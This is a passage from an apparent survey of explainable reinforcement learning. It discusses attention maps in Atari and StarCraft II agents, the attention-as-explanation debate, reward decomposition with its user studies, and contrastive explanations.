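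In one experiment, researchers wanted to show that what an agent attends to directly influences its actions and does not merely accompany them. They pasted an extra fish into the picture of the game Seaquest, coming from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. The attention map lit up at the fish, and the agent moved towards it and fired. Because the fish existed only in the picture, the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again.

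This is good evidence that the agent responds to what is on the screen rather than just replaying a memorised sequence. It is weaker evidence about the role of attention, because the fish changed the input to the whole network, and an agent without an attention layer might have fired at it too. A direct test would leave the fish in place and remove the attention weight on it.

In another experiment, Mott and colleagues altered the attention weights themselves. They set every weight below a tenth of the map's largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest, and let the agent play. Over 15 runs per game, it scored 88% of its normal score on Breakout, 89% on Ms. Pacman, 116% on Seaquest and 98% on Space Invaders. They conclude that performance did not suffer. With uncertainties of 11 to 29 percentage points, a modest loss is possible, but the agent clearly does not need much information from the areas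 with low weights. The experiment does not show how the agent uses the areas it attends to most.

They also compared the attention maps with blur maps, which they computed from action probabilities so a shift common to all the logits could not distort them. In their Ms. Pacman example, the policy was sensitive mainly to the area around Pac-Man, which matched one of the four attention maps. The map that ran along the corridors matched the areas that affected the state-value. This weakens the claim about choosing routes because the network may only have been predicting its reward, as with Greydanus and colleagues' "tunneling mode" in Breakout.

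### Keys, locks and StarCraft II

In the agent from *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018), every grid cell produces its own query, key and value. Each cell therefore has attention weights over all the cells, and these can show which objects the network relates to each other.

Researchers examined the attention weights in Box-World, a puzzle set in a room of 12 by 12 pixels. The player collects coloured keys to open boxes with matching locks and eventually reach a gem. Opening one wrong box can make a level unsolvable. In one set of weights, the cell containing a key gave the most weight to the locks that the key could open.

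Since a key and its lock had the same colour, the network might have been just matching colours. Zambaldi and colleagues repeated the analysis with inputs in which the pairing of keys and locks was arbitrary, and they found the same links. After training on levels with solutions of up to four boxes, the agent solved over 88% of levels that needed six, eight or ten, while an agent without attention solved 5% or fewer. On levels that required a key-lock pairing never needed in training, the agent with attention solved 97% and the one without solved 13%.

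These results support the idea that the attention layers relate keys to locks in a general way, but they don't show that a particular attention weight led to a particular move. To test that, an experimenter could shift a key's attention weight to the wrong lock and see whether the agent goes there.

A larger version of the agent played seven small StarCraft II scenarios and outscored a grandmaster on four. Its cells are patches of the game map rather than soldiers or buildings, so an attention map could not distinguish between two units in the same patch. This would matter to someone asking why the agent attacked one of them.

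### The dispute over attention in language models

The main debate about whether attention weights explain a model's decisions comes from natural-language processing. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) hold that, to count as explanations, the weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and very different weights should lead to different outputs. Most of their models read a text with a recurrent network, which combines information from earlier and later words, and then applied attention for tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive.

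Neither requirement held reliably. On film reviews, the rank correlation of attention averaged 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word. Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the model had given high weight to "waste", but they found weights that favoured "was" and left the output at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Changing the weights did change the output in some cases, such as when a few words in a hospital record clearly indicated diabetes.

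In the Pong table, different weights can give the same output. If the ball and the paddle swap weights, the output is still 9.1, because both cells hold the value 10. The map would highlight the paddle, but the agent would make the same move.

Jain and Wallace suspected another cause. The recurrent network may have mixed information from every word into every position before the model applies attention. When they used a simple network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also notes that the input to an attention layer need not be the input to the model. In the Pong example, an earlier layer might have copied the paddle's height into the ball's cell. The map would then give the ball a weight of 0.67, even though the number in its cell came from the paddle.

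Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace's altered weights did not come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for new ones for each text. A film review has 179 words on average and the output is a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many sets of weights produce the same one. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to give the same outputs as the first with different attention weights. They succeeded on several data sets, but the weights differed less than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested.

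Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the original weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905, compared with 0.863 when all words had equal weight and 0.700 with weights from a second model trained to produce different ones. So the original weights had picked out useful words. They conclude that attention can still provide plausible explanations, but that people should hesitate to treat it as the one faithful explanation.

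The two sets of findings are compatible, because attention weights can identify words that are useful for the task even if the model's output barely depends on the weights. That lack of dependence is the more serious problem for faithfulness. If moving the weight from "waste" to "was" doesn't change the output, the weight on "waste" doesn't explain why the model classified the review as negative. A second model with different attention is weaker evidence against faithfulness, since two models can reach the same answers in different ways.

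The dispute continued after these two papers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants faithful importance scores should use saliency methods, because they are designed to provide them. However, the tests on Atari agents show that saliency methods have serious problems of their own. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention agrees with gradient measures. They still rejected attention as an explanation after experiments with people, but they were studying trust and reliance rather than faithfulness. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, predicted that the debate would not end soon.

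### What carries over to agents

Mixing before attention is a problem for agents too. Going by the layer sizes in Mott and colleagues' appendix, each cell draws on a square of about 36 by 36 pixels in the current frame. The memory beneath the attention layer can also pass information from each cell to its neighbours at every step, so an object at one edge of the screen could affect a cell at the opposite edge in under 30 steps. Training may not produce such long-range mixing, but the design allows it, so a bright cell may not represent the object shown there.

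Agents with memory pose a further problem that the text classifiers did not. The part of Mott and colleagues' agent that chooses actions also receives the previous action and reward, and it retains information from earlier frames, so a move could depend on something the current attention maps do not show.

Swapping attention weights should often be harmless in games too, because objects move together, as the ball and the opponent's paddle do in Pong. But agents allow a stricter test than text classifiers do, because the experimenter can alter the weights, let the agent play on for thousands of steps, and see whether small errors add up to a lower score. To test the trip wires, for example, the experimenter could remove the weight at the spot beside the ship and see whether the agent still dodges, much as Bush and colleagues edited their Sokoban agent's internal activity.

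Wiegreffe and Pinter propose checking first whether a model needs attention at all. When they retrained a news classifier with all its weights equal, its F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so they dropped that data set from the debate. Comparable experiments with agents have had mixed results:

- **Mott and colleagues** trained agents whose queries did not depend on memory. They report significant drops on six of seven games, but their table supports only five. On Enduro all the agents scored about 275%, and on Seaquest an agent with fixed queries did far better than the original (1,436% against 28%).
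- **Zambaldi and colleagues** found that attention was clearly useful in Box-World, where agents with it solved over 98% of levels and agents without it under 75%. In StarCraft II the gap was often small. On one combat scenario the scores were 303 and 295, and on a resource-gathering one the agent without attention was ahead.
- Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, added an attention module to a standard Atari network and found that it played about as well as before. On Breakout it averaged 624 points with the module and 618 without.

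Nikulin and colleagues present this as an advantage because the maps don't reduce performance. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, it is also a reason for caution, although a network that could have learned the task without attention may still depend on it after being trained with it.

The maps from Nikulin and colleagues' module also need careful reading. The module uses ln(1 + eˣ) instead of softmax, so the weights are positive but do not add up to 1. The map shows only these weights, but the module multiplies each weight by the content of its cell, so a large weight contributes little when that content is close to zero.

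Nikulin and colleagues saw familiar strategies in their maps. In Breakout, attention settled on the end of a tunnel once it was complete, which they took to mean that the agent treated shooting the ball through it as a good strategy. In Seaquest, attention gathered around the oxygen bar when it was nearly empty, and the submarine rose to refill. An easy test of whether the agent responds to the bar would be to draw it almost empty while the tank is full and see whether the submarine still surfaces.

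### Comparing maps with human gaze

Nikulin and colleagues also tested whether their maps highlighted the places where people look. They used eye-tracking recordings of people playing five Atari games and measured how bright the map was at the points where players looked. A score of 0 means the map was no brighter there than on the rest of the screen, and 1 means it was brighter by one standard deviation.

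| Attention design | Breakout | Enduro | Ms. Pacman | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | 0.51 | 1.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.66 |
| Main design, summed over the screen | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 1.57 |
| Design with sharper maps | 1.39 | 0.63 | −0.14 | 0.80 | −0.23 |
| DAQN (earlier design) | 1.34 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 1.90 |
| RS-PPO (earlier design) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.78 |

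They write that all the designs did better than random, but two of the averages are below zero. No design was consistently the most human-like, and higher game scores did not go with a closer match to human gaze. The main design had the highest average game score of the five on every game in the table, but its maps matched human gaze best only on Enduro and worst of all on Breakout.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, using blur maps of agents without attention layers. Agents get into situations that expert players avoid, so the researchers trained a network on recorded eye movements to predict where a person would look. Over six games, the correlation between the agents' maps and predicted gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after. During training, game score and similarity to human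 gaze rose together, with an average correlation of 0.813.

This result is interesting as a finding about learning, but it does not validate the maps. Score and similarity could both rise because training continues. Even the untrained networks reached more than half the final similarity. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the networks' sensitivity to conspicuous visual features, and the randomisation tests showed that a map can look sensible for similar reasons.

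Gaze also leaves out much of what people use. Players can remember how many lives they have left without looking at the display, and they rarely look at their own character. In Breakout, agents trained to give great weight to distant rewards had maps that highlighted the number of lives. Such a map would score poorly against human gaze even if the agent did use the display. A faithful map of Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents would likewise score poorly against experts' choices.

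Guo and colleagues tried to diagnose agents' mistakes by comparing their attention maps with human gaze. They collected 100 frames from just before an agent lost a life in each of five games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps resembled human gaze less in these frames than in normal play, and the researchers concluded that the agents were missing important objects. In Ms. Pacman and Seaquest, the maps resembled human gaze more. In one frame, the map highlighted both Pac-Man and the ghost, as a person's gaze would, but the agent ran into the ghost. The researchers concluded that such agents attended to the right objects but made bad decisions.

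That diagnosis may be right, but it assumes that the blur map is faithful, and blur maps can highlight objects that do not affect the agent's choice of move. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps cannot establish causes, and they recommend using differences between the maps and human gaze to find frames worth investigating.

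## Splitting the agent's preference into kinds of reward

A saliency or attention map marks places on the screen but does not show what the agent expects to gain or lose there. If a ghost lights up in Ms. Pacman, a viewer can't tell whether the agent is chasing it for points or running away. Reward decomposition explains a choice by the kinds of reward the agent expects from it. Many games give rewards for several things, and the training program usually adds these rewards together before the agent receives them. For example, OpenAI trained its agents for the team battle game Dota 2 on a sum of more than ten types of reward, including kills, deaths and net worth. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues kept the types separate and trained agents to predict each one.

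### A Q-value for each type of reward

The designers first split the reward into named types. If R_c is the reward of type *c*, the total reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

The agent then learns a separate Q-value for each type, Q_c(s, a), which estimates the future reward of that type alone. A Q-value is an expected sum of rewards, and the sum is the same whether one adds the rewards up moment by moment or type by type, so

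Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The agent takes the action with the highest total. To explain why it preferred action a₁ to action a₂, one subtracts the components:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is an advantage of a₁, and a negative one is a drawback. Erwig, Fern and colleagues introduced this comparison in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018) and called it a reward difference explanation. It usually appears as a bar chart with one bar for each type of reward.

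The differences for each kind of reward add up to Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂), which is the agent's whole preference for a₁ over a₂. The agent chooses by these same numbers, so there is no need to estimate their influence by blurring the screen. Subtracting also cancels the state-value, which is the same for both actions, so adding a constant to both Q-values does not change the result.

The method suits agents that choose actions by Q-value. An actor-critic agent samples its actions from the actor's logits, so splitting the critic's estimate into components would explain the critic's prediction but not why the agent chose an action.

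### Why the components must follow one policy

After each move, the training program nudges every component towards a slightly better-informed estimate:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)]

Here r_c is the reward of type *c* that followed the move, s′ is the next situation, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The action a⁺ has the highest total Q-value in s′. Every component uses the same a⁺, because the agent can make only one move at a time.

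Van Seijen and colleagues (2017) designed an earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), for faster learning, not for explanation. It lets each component use whichever next action is best for its own type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues show how this can fail in Cliffworld, a small grid with gold bars, cliffs, a monster and a treasure that is worth 15 and ends the episode when taken. In the square just below the treasure, the HRA agent repeatedly moved right into a wall until the episode ran out.

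The arithmetic is easy to follow if we suppose that there is a single gold bar, worth 10, five steps away. With the experiment's γ of 0.99, the values are:

| Move | Treasure | Gold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, which takes the treasure | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Right, into the wall, with separately trained components | 14.85 | 9.51 | 24.36 |
| Right, into the wall, with components trained on one policy | 14.85 | 0 | 14.85 |

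The treasure component is calculated as if the agent will go up next, while the gold component is calculated as if it will head for the gold. The HRA total counts both rewards, although the agent can't follow both plans. When the agent returns to the same square, it makes the same calculation and hits the wall again. With a shared policy, both components are calculated as if the agent will go up next, so going up immediately is best.

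From a chart of the HRA agent's components, a reader would conclude that it moved right to get the gold. The chart is faithful in that the gold component did decide the move, but the agent's policy never collects any gold. The components can therefore describe what the agent will get only if they are consistent with one policy.

A third method, SARSA, updates each component using the action the agent takes next in training. All the components then share a policy, but that policy includes random exploratory moves. The agent usually stops exploring once training ends, so its Q-values assume random moves that it no longer makes. Reducing exploration during training would not solve this, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try them to learn those values.

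Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that with their rule each component converges to its correct value under the best policy, provided that a table stores a separate value for each pair of situation and action and the agent keeps trying every pair. The proof does not cover deep networks. In Cliffworld, they compared the learned components with exact values and found almost no error for their rule or SARSA, but a large error for HRA. The networks in that test were linear with one input per grid square, which makes them equivalent to a table, so the test provides little evidence about larger networks.

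They also tried the method on Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires a rocket's engines to land it safely. They split the reward into eight types. Some rewarded or penalized the things that actually mattered, such as landing, crashing and burning fuel. Others were shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as one for getting closer to the landing pad. The decomposition showed that the shaping rewards almost entirely determined the agent's decisions, even near the ground, where the researchers thought that avoiding a crash should matter most. Anyone who wanted the agent to base its decisions on landing safely would need to know this, and the total Q-values would not have revealed it.

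### The smallest set of reasons that suffices

A chart with ten or more bars for each action can be hard to take in. A minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) selects the few differences that are enough to settle the preference. To find it, one first adds up the drawbacks of the chosen action:

d = Σ |Δ_c|, over the types where Δ_c is negative

The positive part, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than *d*. Adding advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds *d* produces this set.

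The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why every advantage in MSX⁺ is needed. Let *v* be the sum of all the advantages in MSX⁺ except the smallest. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of drawbacks whose sizes add up to more than *v*. If several sets tie for smallest, MSX⁻ is the one with the largest sum.

Suppose an agent in a war game attacks the northern fort instead of the southern one, with these invented differences:

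| Type of reward | Difference in favour of the northern fort | In the MSX? |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy forts destroyed | +9 | Yes |
| Enemy forts damaged | +6 | Yes |
| Enemy towns damaged | +1 | No |
| Friendly forts damaged | −8 | Yes |
| Friendly forts destroyed | −4 | Yes |
| Total | +4 | |

The drawbacks add up to 12. The advantage of 9 is less than 12, but 9 + 6 = 15 exceeds it, so MSX⁺ contains +9 and +6. Without the 6, the remaining advantage would be v = 9. The drawback of 8 does not exceed 9, but 8 + 4 = 12 does, so MSX⁻ contains both drawbacks. This means the agent chose the northern fort because it expected gains of 9 and 6 from destroying and damaging enemy forts, which outweighed expected losses of 8 and 4 among friendly ones.

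This explanation leaves out only one of the five differences, but others are much shorter. Erwig and colleagues trained an agent to collect fruit on a grid where lightning struck at random. They treated each of the eight fruit locations as a separate type of reward and lightning as a ninth. In the vast majority of comparisons between two moves, a single type was enough to explain the agent's preference. For example, one fruit was enough to explain why the agent preferred moving right to moving left, because its advantage of 0.14 outweighed the total drawbacks of about 0.12.

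Both papers treat the explanation as empty when the chosen action has no drawbacks. A program that follows the 2019 formula literally would instead return the largest advantage, because an empty set adds up to 0, which is not greater than d = 0.

### When the agent's estimate is wrong

Now suppose the agent has underestimated the damage to friendly forts, and the −8 should have been −14. The true drawbacks add up to 18 and the advantages to only 16, so the agent should prefer the southern fort by 2. The explanation would still be that gains of 9 and 6 outweighed losses of 8 and 4. It would also still be faithful, because the agent did choose by those numbers, even though the choice was a mistake.

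With the right estimate, the agent would have attacked the southern fort. The explanation would then have listed 14 and 4 as the advantages and 9 and 6 as the drawbacks. The margin was 4, so an error of slightly more than 4 in any one component could have reversed the choice. The bar chart doesn't show how accurate each estimate is.

Some errors are visible from the components alone. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed that the HRA agent predicted large positive totals for rewards that could only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. They traced the problem to the optimizer, which had pushed some values slightly above zero early in training. Later updates built on those values and amplified the error. The researchers doubt that anyone would have noticed this from the Q-values summed across components.

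The −8 in the example has a plausible sign and size, so finding that error would take other evidence. In a simulator, an experimenter could return to the same situation many times, try each action, let the agent play on, and record how much reward of each type it received. This would check the agent's estimates against the simulation, though it couldn't show whether the simulation was realistic.

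### What the components leave out

Designers choose the types of reward, and their choice can change the explanation without changing the agent's preference. Suppose the designers of the war game had combined "enemy forts destroyed" and "friendly forts damaged" into one type called "balance of forts". The differences would be +1, +6, +1 and −4, which still add up to +4. The minimal explanation would be a gain of 6 against a loss of 4, and it would omit the largest trade-off in the decision. Splitting a type can make the explanation longer. If the designers had divided the +9 equally among three kinds of fort, the explanation would need four advantages instead of two.

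A component also doesn't show which features of the situation led to the estimate. The −8 for friendly forts might come from the position of enemy troops, the health of the forts, or some accidental clue like the opponent's paddle in Pong. Researchers can make a saliency map for each component, but these maps have the same problems as other saliency maps, and there are more of them to interpret.

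The agent also has to learn the components during training, so an agent that has already learned from a single combined reward has none to display. For this reason, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* classes reward decomposition as an intrinsic method, one built into the agent. Only the comparison between two actions and the selection of the most important differences are post hoc.

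One could train a second network to predict how much of each type of reward a finished agent's policy will earn. That would make the method fully post hoc, but the agent would not use these predictions to choose its actions, so they could be accurate without being the reason for its choices.

Training an agent with separate reward components doesn't necessarily make it perform worse. In the same paper, Septon and colleagues compared an ordinary agent with a decomposed one on a simulated motorway and found that their average rewards were in the same range. Van Seijen and colleagues reported better scores on a Pacman game with HRA. But an organisation that wants to explain an agent it already uses would have to train a new one, which might behave differently.

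### Strategic choices in StarCraft II

Pocius and colleagues built three StarCraft II tasks to test explanations on decisions with lasting consequences. They simplified the game's actions but kept building, fighting, moving and scouting, the kinds of decision that people had looked for when evaluating StarCraft agents in an earlier study.

In the tactical task, the agent commands five soldiers in the middle of a map. Each of the four corners has an enemy group of three units, drawn at random from six types. The agent chooses which group to attack, the game plays out the battle, and the agent chooses again until all its soldiers are dead. The agent receives a separate kind of reward for damaging each type of enemy unit.

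In the macro-management task, the agent builds an army and an economy to defeat an opponent, but doesn't control the individual battles. About every five seconds, it can produce soldiers immediately, construct a building that supplies them at a steady rate, or invest in its economy so that its army grows faster later. Investing too much leaves it open to an early attack, while investing too little lets the opponent eventually outproduce it.

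The third task adds hidden information. Two agents build armies without seeing each other's base, and then the game simulates a battle. Each agent can follow one of three building strategies, each strong against one of the other two and weak against the other. Changing strategy carries a penalty. Instead of building, an agent can use a turn to scout the opponent's base or block the opponent from scouting.

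The two-page paper shows an explanation only for the tactical task. The agent attacked the bottom left group instead of the top left one, mainly because it expected more reward for damaging marines, a type of infantry. This makes clear which reward the agent was trying to gain, but not why attacking the bottom left group should lead to more damage to marines over the rest of the episode. The researchers didn't test whether the explanation helped anyone.

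Reward decomposition is less useful in the other two tasks. Their only reward is for winning, so there is nothing to split, and the explanation of any choice would be that the agent expected it to make winning more likely. Designers could add rewards for scouting or for building up the economy, but these would change what the agent learns to do, and in Lunar Lander such additions came to dominate the agent's decisions. They could instead label each win by how the agent achieved it, such as through an early attack or a stronger economy. This would split the reward into a component for each way of winning without changing the total. Pocius and colleagues did not try this, and the labels would still not show how a particular decision leads to a win.

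### Bars and maps in a tank game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested reward bars with people and reported the study first in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), then more fully in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They built a simple strategy game in which a tank in the middle of a map must attack an object in one of the four quadrants. The objects are friendly or hostile forts, towns, cities and tanks. The agent gains points for harming enemies and loses them when it or its friends suffer damage. Its Q-values had six components, one each for damaging and destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

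The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and none had studied computer science or taken a course on AI. The researchers split them into four groups. One saw only the game and the score, and the others saw these plus saliency maps, reward bars for all four possible attacks, or both. The researchers made the maps by changing an object's properties, for instance turning a friend into an enemy, and recording how much a reward component changed.

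Each session lasted about two hours and covered 14 of the agent's decisions. For each one, participants looked at the map and predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its move and their group's explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, participants described in their own words how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

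People who saw both bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither type of explanation alone led to a significant improvement over the control group. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw bars, with or without maps, did significantly better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

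The grading makes these results harder to interpret. A quarter of the marks were for writing that the agent tries to maximise its score. The experimenters had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so anyone who saw them had a strong hint about this point without learning anything specific to this agent. Of the 46 people who made the point, 36 had seen the bars.

The descriptions also differed in finer details:

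| What participants noticed | People who noticed it | How many had seen the relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent considers future score as well as present score | 13 | 9 had seen bars |
| The agent expects penalties that it should not expect | 8 | 8 had seen bars |
| The agent behaves differently when it is about to die | 15 | 10 had seen maps |

About half the participants saw bars and half saw maps, so 9 out of 13 and 10 out of 15 could easily be chance. The middle row is more convincing, and it concerns a real error in the agent. The agent's components predicted heavy losses from damage to friendly forts even for many attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues had trained it with SARSA, and during training it sometimes attacked friends at random. After training it attacked friends only when it had no other choice, but its Q-values still included the losses from those random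 attacks.

The bars here faithfully showed a wrong estimate, as in the war-game example. With them, eight people spotted the error, only about one in eight of those who saw the bars. The participant with the highest score suggested that the error led the agent to attack the largest and healthiest enemy so that it would die sooner and not have to attack friends later. The researchers did not test this idea, which would have required correcting the estimates and seeing whether the agent chose different targets.

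The explanations were less reliable at helping people predict the agent's next move. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both bars and maps were the least accurate group and people with no explanation were the most accurate. At two others, no group did better than guessing. Each group was the most accurate at some decisions, and no group improved during the session.

Seeing the bars improved people's predictions most when the map included an enemy tank. Many people expected the agent to destroy a tank that threatened a friendly city, but the agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy, probably because none of its six types of reward covered damage to tanks.

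Knowing the expected rewards was not always enough to predict the agent's choice. In one decision, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and everyone who had seen only the reward bars predicted the wrong target. Anderson and colleagues think the choice depended on the agent's own health, which the saliency maps could have shown. However, the group with both explanations did no better than chance on that decision.

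Many participants who saw the bar charts tried to predict the agent's move by imagining what its next chart would look like. Those given the charts as their only explanation referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group, so the charts may have drawn their attention away from the map.

The combined explanation was also hard to use. Each screen could show 24 bars, with five saliency maps for each. The group with both bars and maps ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. People who saw bars rated the task as significantly more mentally demanding than people who saw only maps. The comparison between the group with both and the group with only maps is slightly confounded, because the first could see maps for all four possible attacks and the second only for the attack the agent chose.

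### Ranking an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues published two online studies in 2023 that more clearly favoured reward decomposition. In the first, they trained four agents to drive on a simulated motorway, each with different rewards for the same three behaviours. For example, "Fast and Furious" received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. The second study used three Ms. Pacman agents that favoured ordinary pills, power pills or edible ghosts.

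Participants saw either important moments chosen by the HIGHLIGHTS method or moments drawn at random. Half watched short videos, and the other half saw still images with reward bars. For each pair of reward types, they then said which mattered more to the agent, or whether the agent was indifferent. After the researchers removed careless or very fast responses, 127 people remained in the motorway study and 159 in the Pacman study.

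In both studies, people who saw reward bars judged the agents' priorities significantly better than those who saw videos (p < 0.02 on the motorway, p < 0.001 in Pacman). Choosing important moments to show helped people who watched videos in the Pacman study, but not in the motorway study. Combining this selection with reward bars made no significant difference overall in either study.

However, the task strongly favoured the bars, because people had to rank the types of reward and the bars displayed the agent's expected reward for each type. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have been "too suited" to the task. In Pacman, they also used each agent's Q-values, along with its behaviour, to decide which priorities were correct, so the correct answers came partly from the same numbers that the bars displayed. The studies show that people can read an agent's priorities from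 such a chart, but they don't test whether people can use it to predict a move or find a mistake.

Close priorities were still difficult to tell apart. The researchers report separate figures for two such cases:

| Explanation | "Fast and Furious": speeding up over changing lanes | Pacman: ghosts over ordinary pills |
|---|---|---|
| Important moments with bars | 55% | 31% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
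| Important moments, video | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments, video | 18% | 12% |

Random guessing among three possible answers would give 33%, and no group reached that level in the Pacman case. The paper presents these figures as evidence that important moments help when priorities are close. This may be true, but the motorway figures for the two groups with bars have wide, overlapping margins of error.

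The Pacman study also showed bars only for the action the agent chose, because several of the joystick's moves have the same effect. With no second action for comparison, readers can't tell how much of a bar's height comes from the move and how much from the situation. A tall bar for ordinary pills may mean only that the maze is full of them, whichever way Pac-Man turns. The bars therefore help readers learn what the agent generally pursues but do little to explain a particular turn.

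Another problem is that these agents used HRA, in which each component learns separately. Septon and colleagues write that the values reflect the agent's "true decision-making policy". This is true in that the agent chose its moves by adding up the components, but such components can predict rewards that the agent will never collect, as happened in Cliffworld. In the motorway task, the designers also didn't give the crash penalty its own component, so a chart could not have a separate bar for avoiding a crash.

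People's opinions of the explanations were again a poor guide to how well they understood the agents. In the motorway task, confidence and satisfaction were about the same in all four groups, even though people who were shown the bars gave better answers.

### Splitting the reward by time

Researchers have since combined reward decomposition with other methods. Saulières lists work by Rietz and colleagues (2023) that applies it to two-level agents, in which a high-level policy chooses a subtask and a low-level policy carries it out. This can explain both the overall plan and the individual actions. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, find reward decomposition appealing because it avoids some concerns about other explanation methods. Their approach addresses the missing link to the screen by training the agent to pick out the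 parts of a situation that account for its actions and rewards.

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits the Q-value by time instead of by type. A Q-value combines how large a reward is, how likely it is, and how soon it will come. For example, if γ is 0.98, an even chance of a point in five steps is worth 0.5 × 0.98⁵, or about 0.45. A certain point in 40 steps is worth 0.98⁴⁰, which is also about 0.45. The agent's Q-values for the two would be almost equal, so a reader could not tell from them which reward was uncertain and which was delayed.

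Temporal Reward Decomposition changes the network so that it predicts each of the next *N* rewards separately. One can use these predictions to estimate when the agent expects a reward, how large it will be, and how confident the agent is of getting it. One can also compare how two actions would change future rewards, or measure which parts of the screen affect the predicted rewards at different times.

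This version does not need designers to name the types of reward, so it could also apply to a game where the only reward is for winning. There it would show when the agent expects to win, but not how. Like other forms of reward decomposition, it involves changing the agent's own estimator, and its predictions can be wrong.

Some of the same researchers later ran the goal-identification test with Ms. Pacman agents. A summary of expected future rewards helped people only a little, and much less than a video from the agent's training did.

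## Explaining why one action and not another

Reward bars compare two actions by the rewards an agent expects from each. But someone who asks why an agent defended one base and left another open usually has a different plan in mind, and wants to know what would have happened if the agent had followed it. A contrastive explanation compares the agent's choice with that alternative, called the foil.

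Miller (2019) surveyed social science research on explanation. According to *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026), Miller thought that perhaps the most important lesson for designers of explainable systems was that people explain things by contrast. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes Hilton, who holds that every "why" contains an implicit "rather than".

People often leave the foil, the alternative they have in mind, unstated. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The question could mean why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why nobody else opened it, and each needs a different answer. A program that picks the foil itself may give a correct answer to a different question from the one the person meant. *Contrastive explanations of BDI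 agents* (2026) therefore suggests letting people name the foil.

### Simulating the foil

The most direct approach is to run both the agent's plan and the alternative, then compare the results. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes how to do this for an agent that crosses a small grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up.

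The method needs the agent's Q-values and a transition model, which predicts the next situation from the current one and an action. If the game's rules aren't available in that form, one can train a model on recorded play. The method also needs classifiers that label situations and results with phrases such as "next to a wall" or "in a trap".

The program first turns the question into a policy by adding a bonus to the actions the user asked about:

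Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Here Q_t is the agent's learned values, Q_I is the bonus, and Q_f is the values the foil policy follows. The bonus has to be large enough to rank the user's action first. It shrinks with the distance *d* from the situation the user asked about, by a factor of exp(−(d/σ)²), which is 0.37 at a distance of σ and almost zero at 3σ. The foil policy therefore follows the user's plan at first and gradually returns to the agent's own policy.

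Next, the program runs both policies through the transition model for a fixed number of steps, translates the two paths into phrases, and removes whatever the paths have in common. For the grid, the answer might be that the user's route, unlike the agent's, ends beside the monster.

The printed formula makes the bonus proportional to the foil's immediate reward minus the reward of the agent's own action. If the foil earns less, as it often will, the bonus becomes a penalty, so an implementation should follow the description of the bonus instead of the formula.

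Even with the right bonus, the answer can go wrong in several ways. Errors in a learned transition model can accumulate over successive steps. When outcomes are uncertain, van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition each time, which hides risks. If each of ten steps carries a 10% risk of losing a unit, the resulting path includes no losses, although the chance of losing at least one is 65%. Removing what the paths share can also discard differences of degree. If one plan loses two soldiers and the other loses twenty, the answer omits "loses soldiers" because it applies to both.

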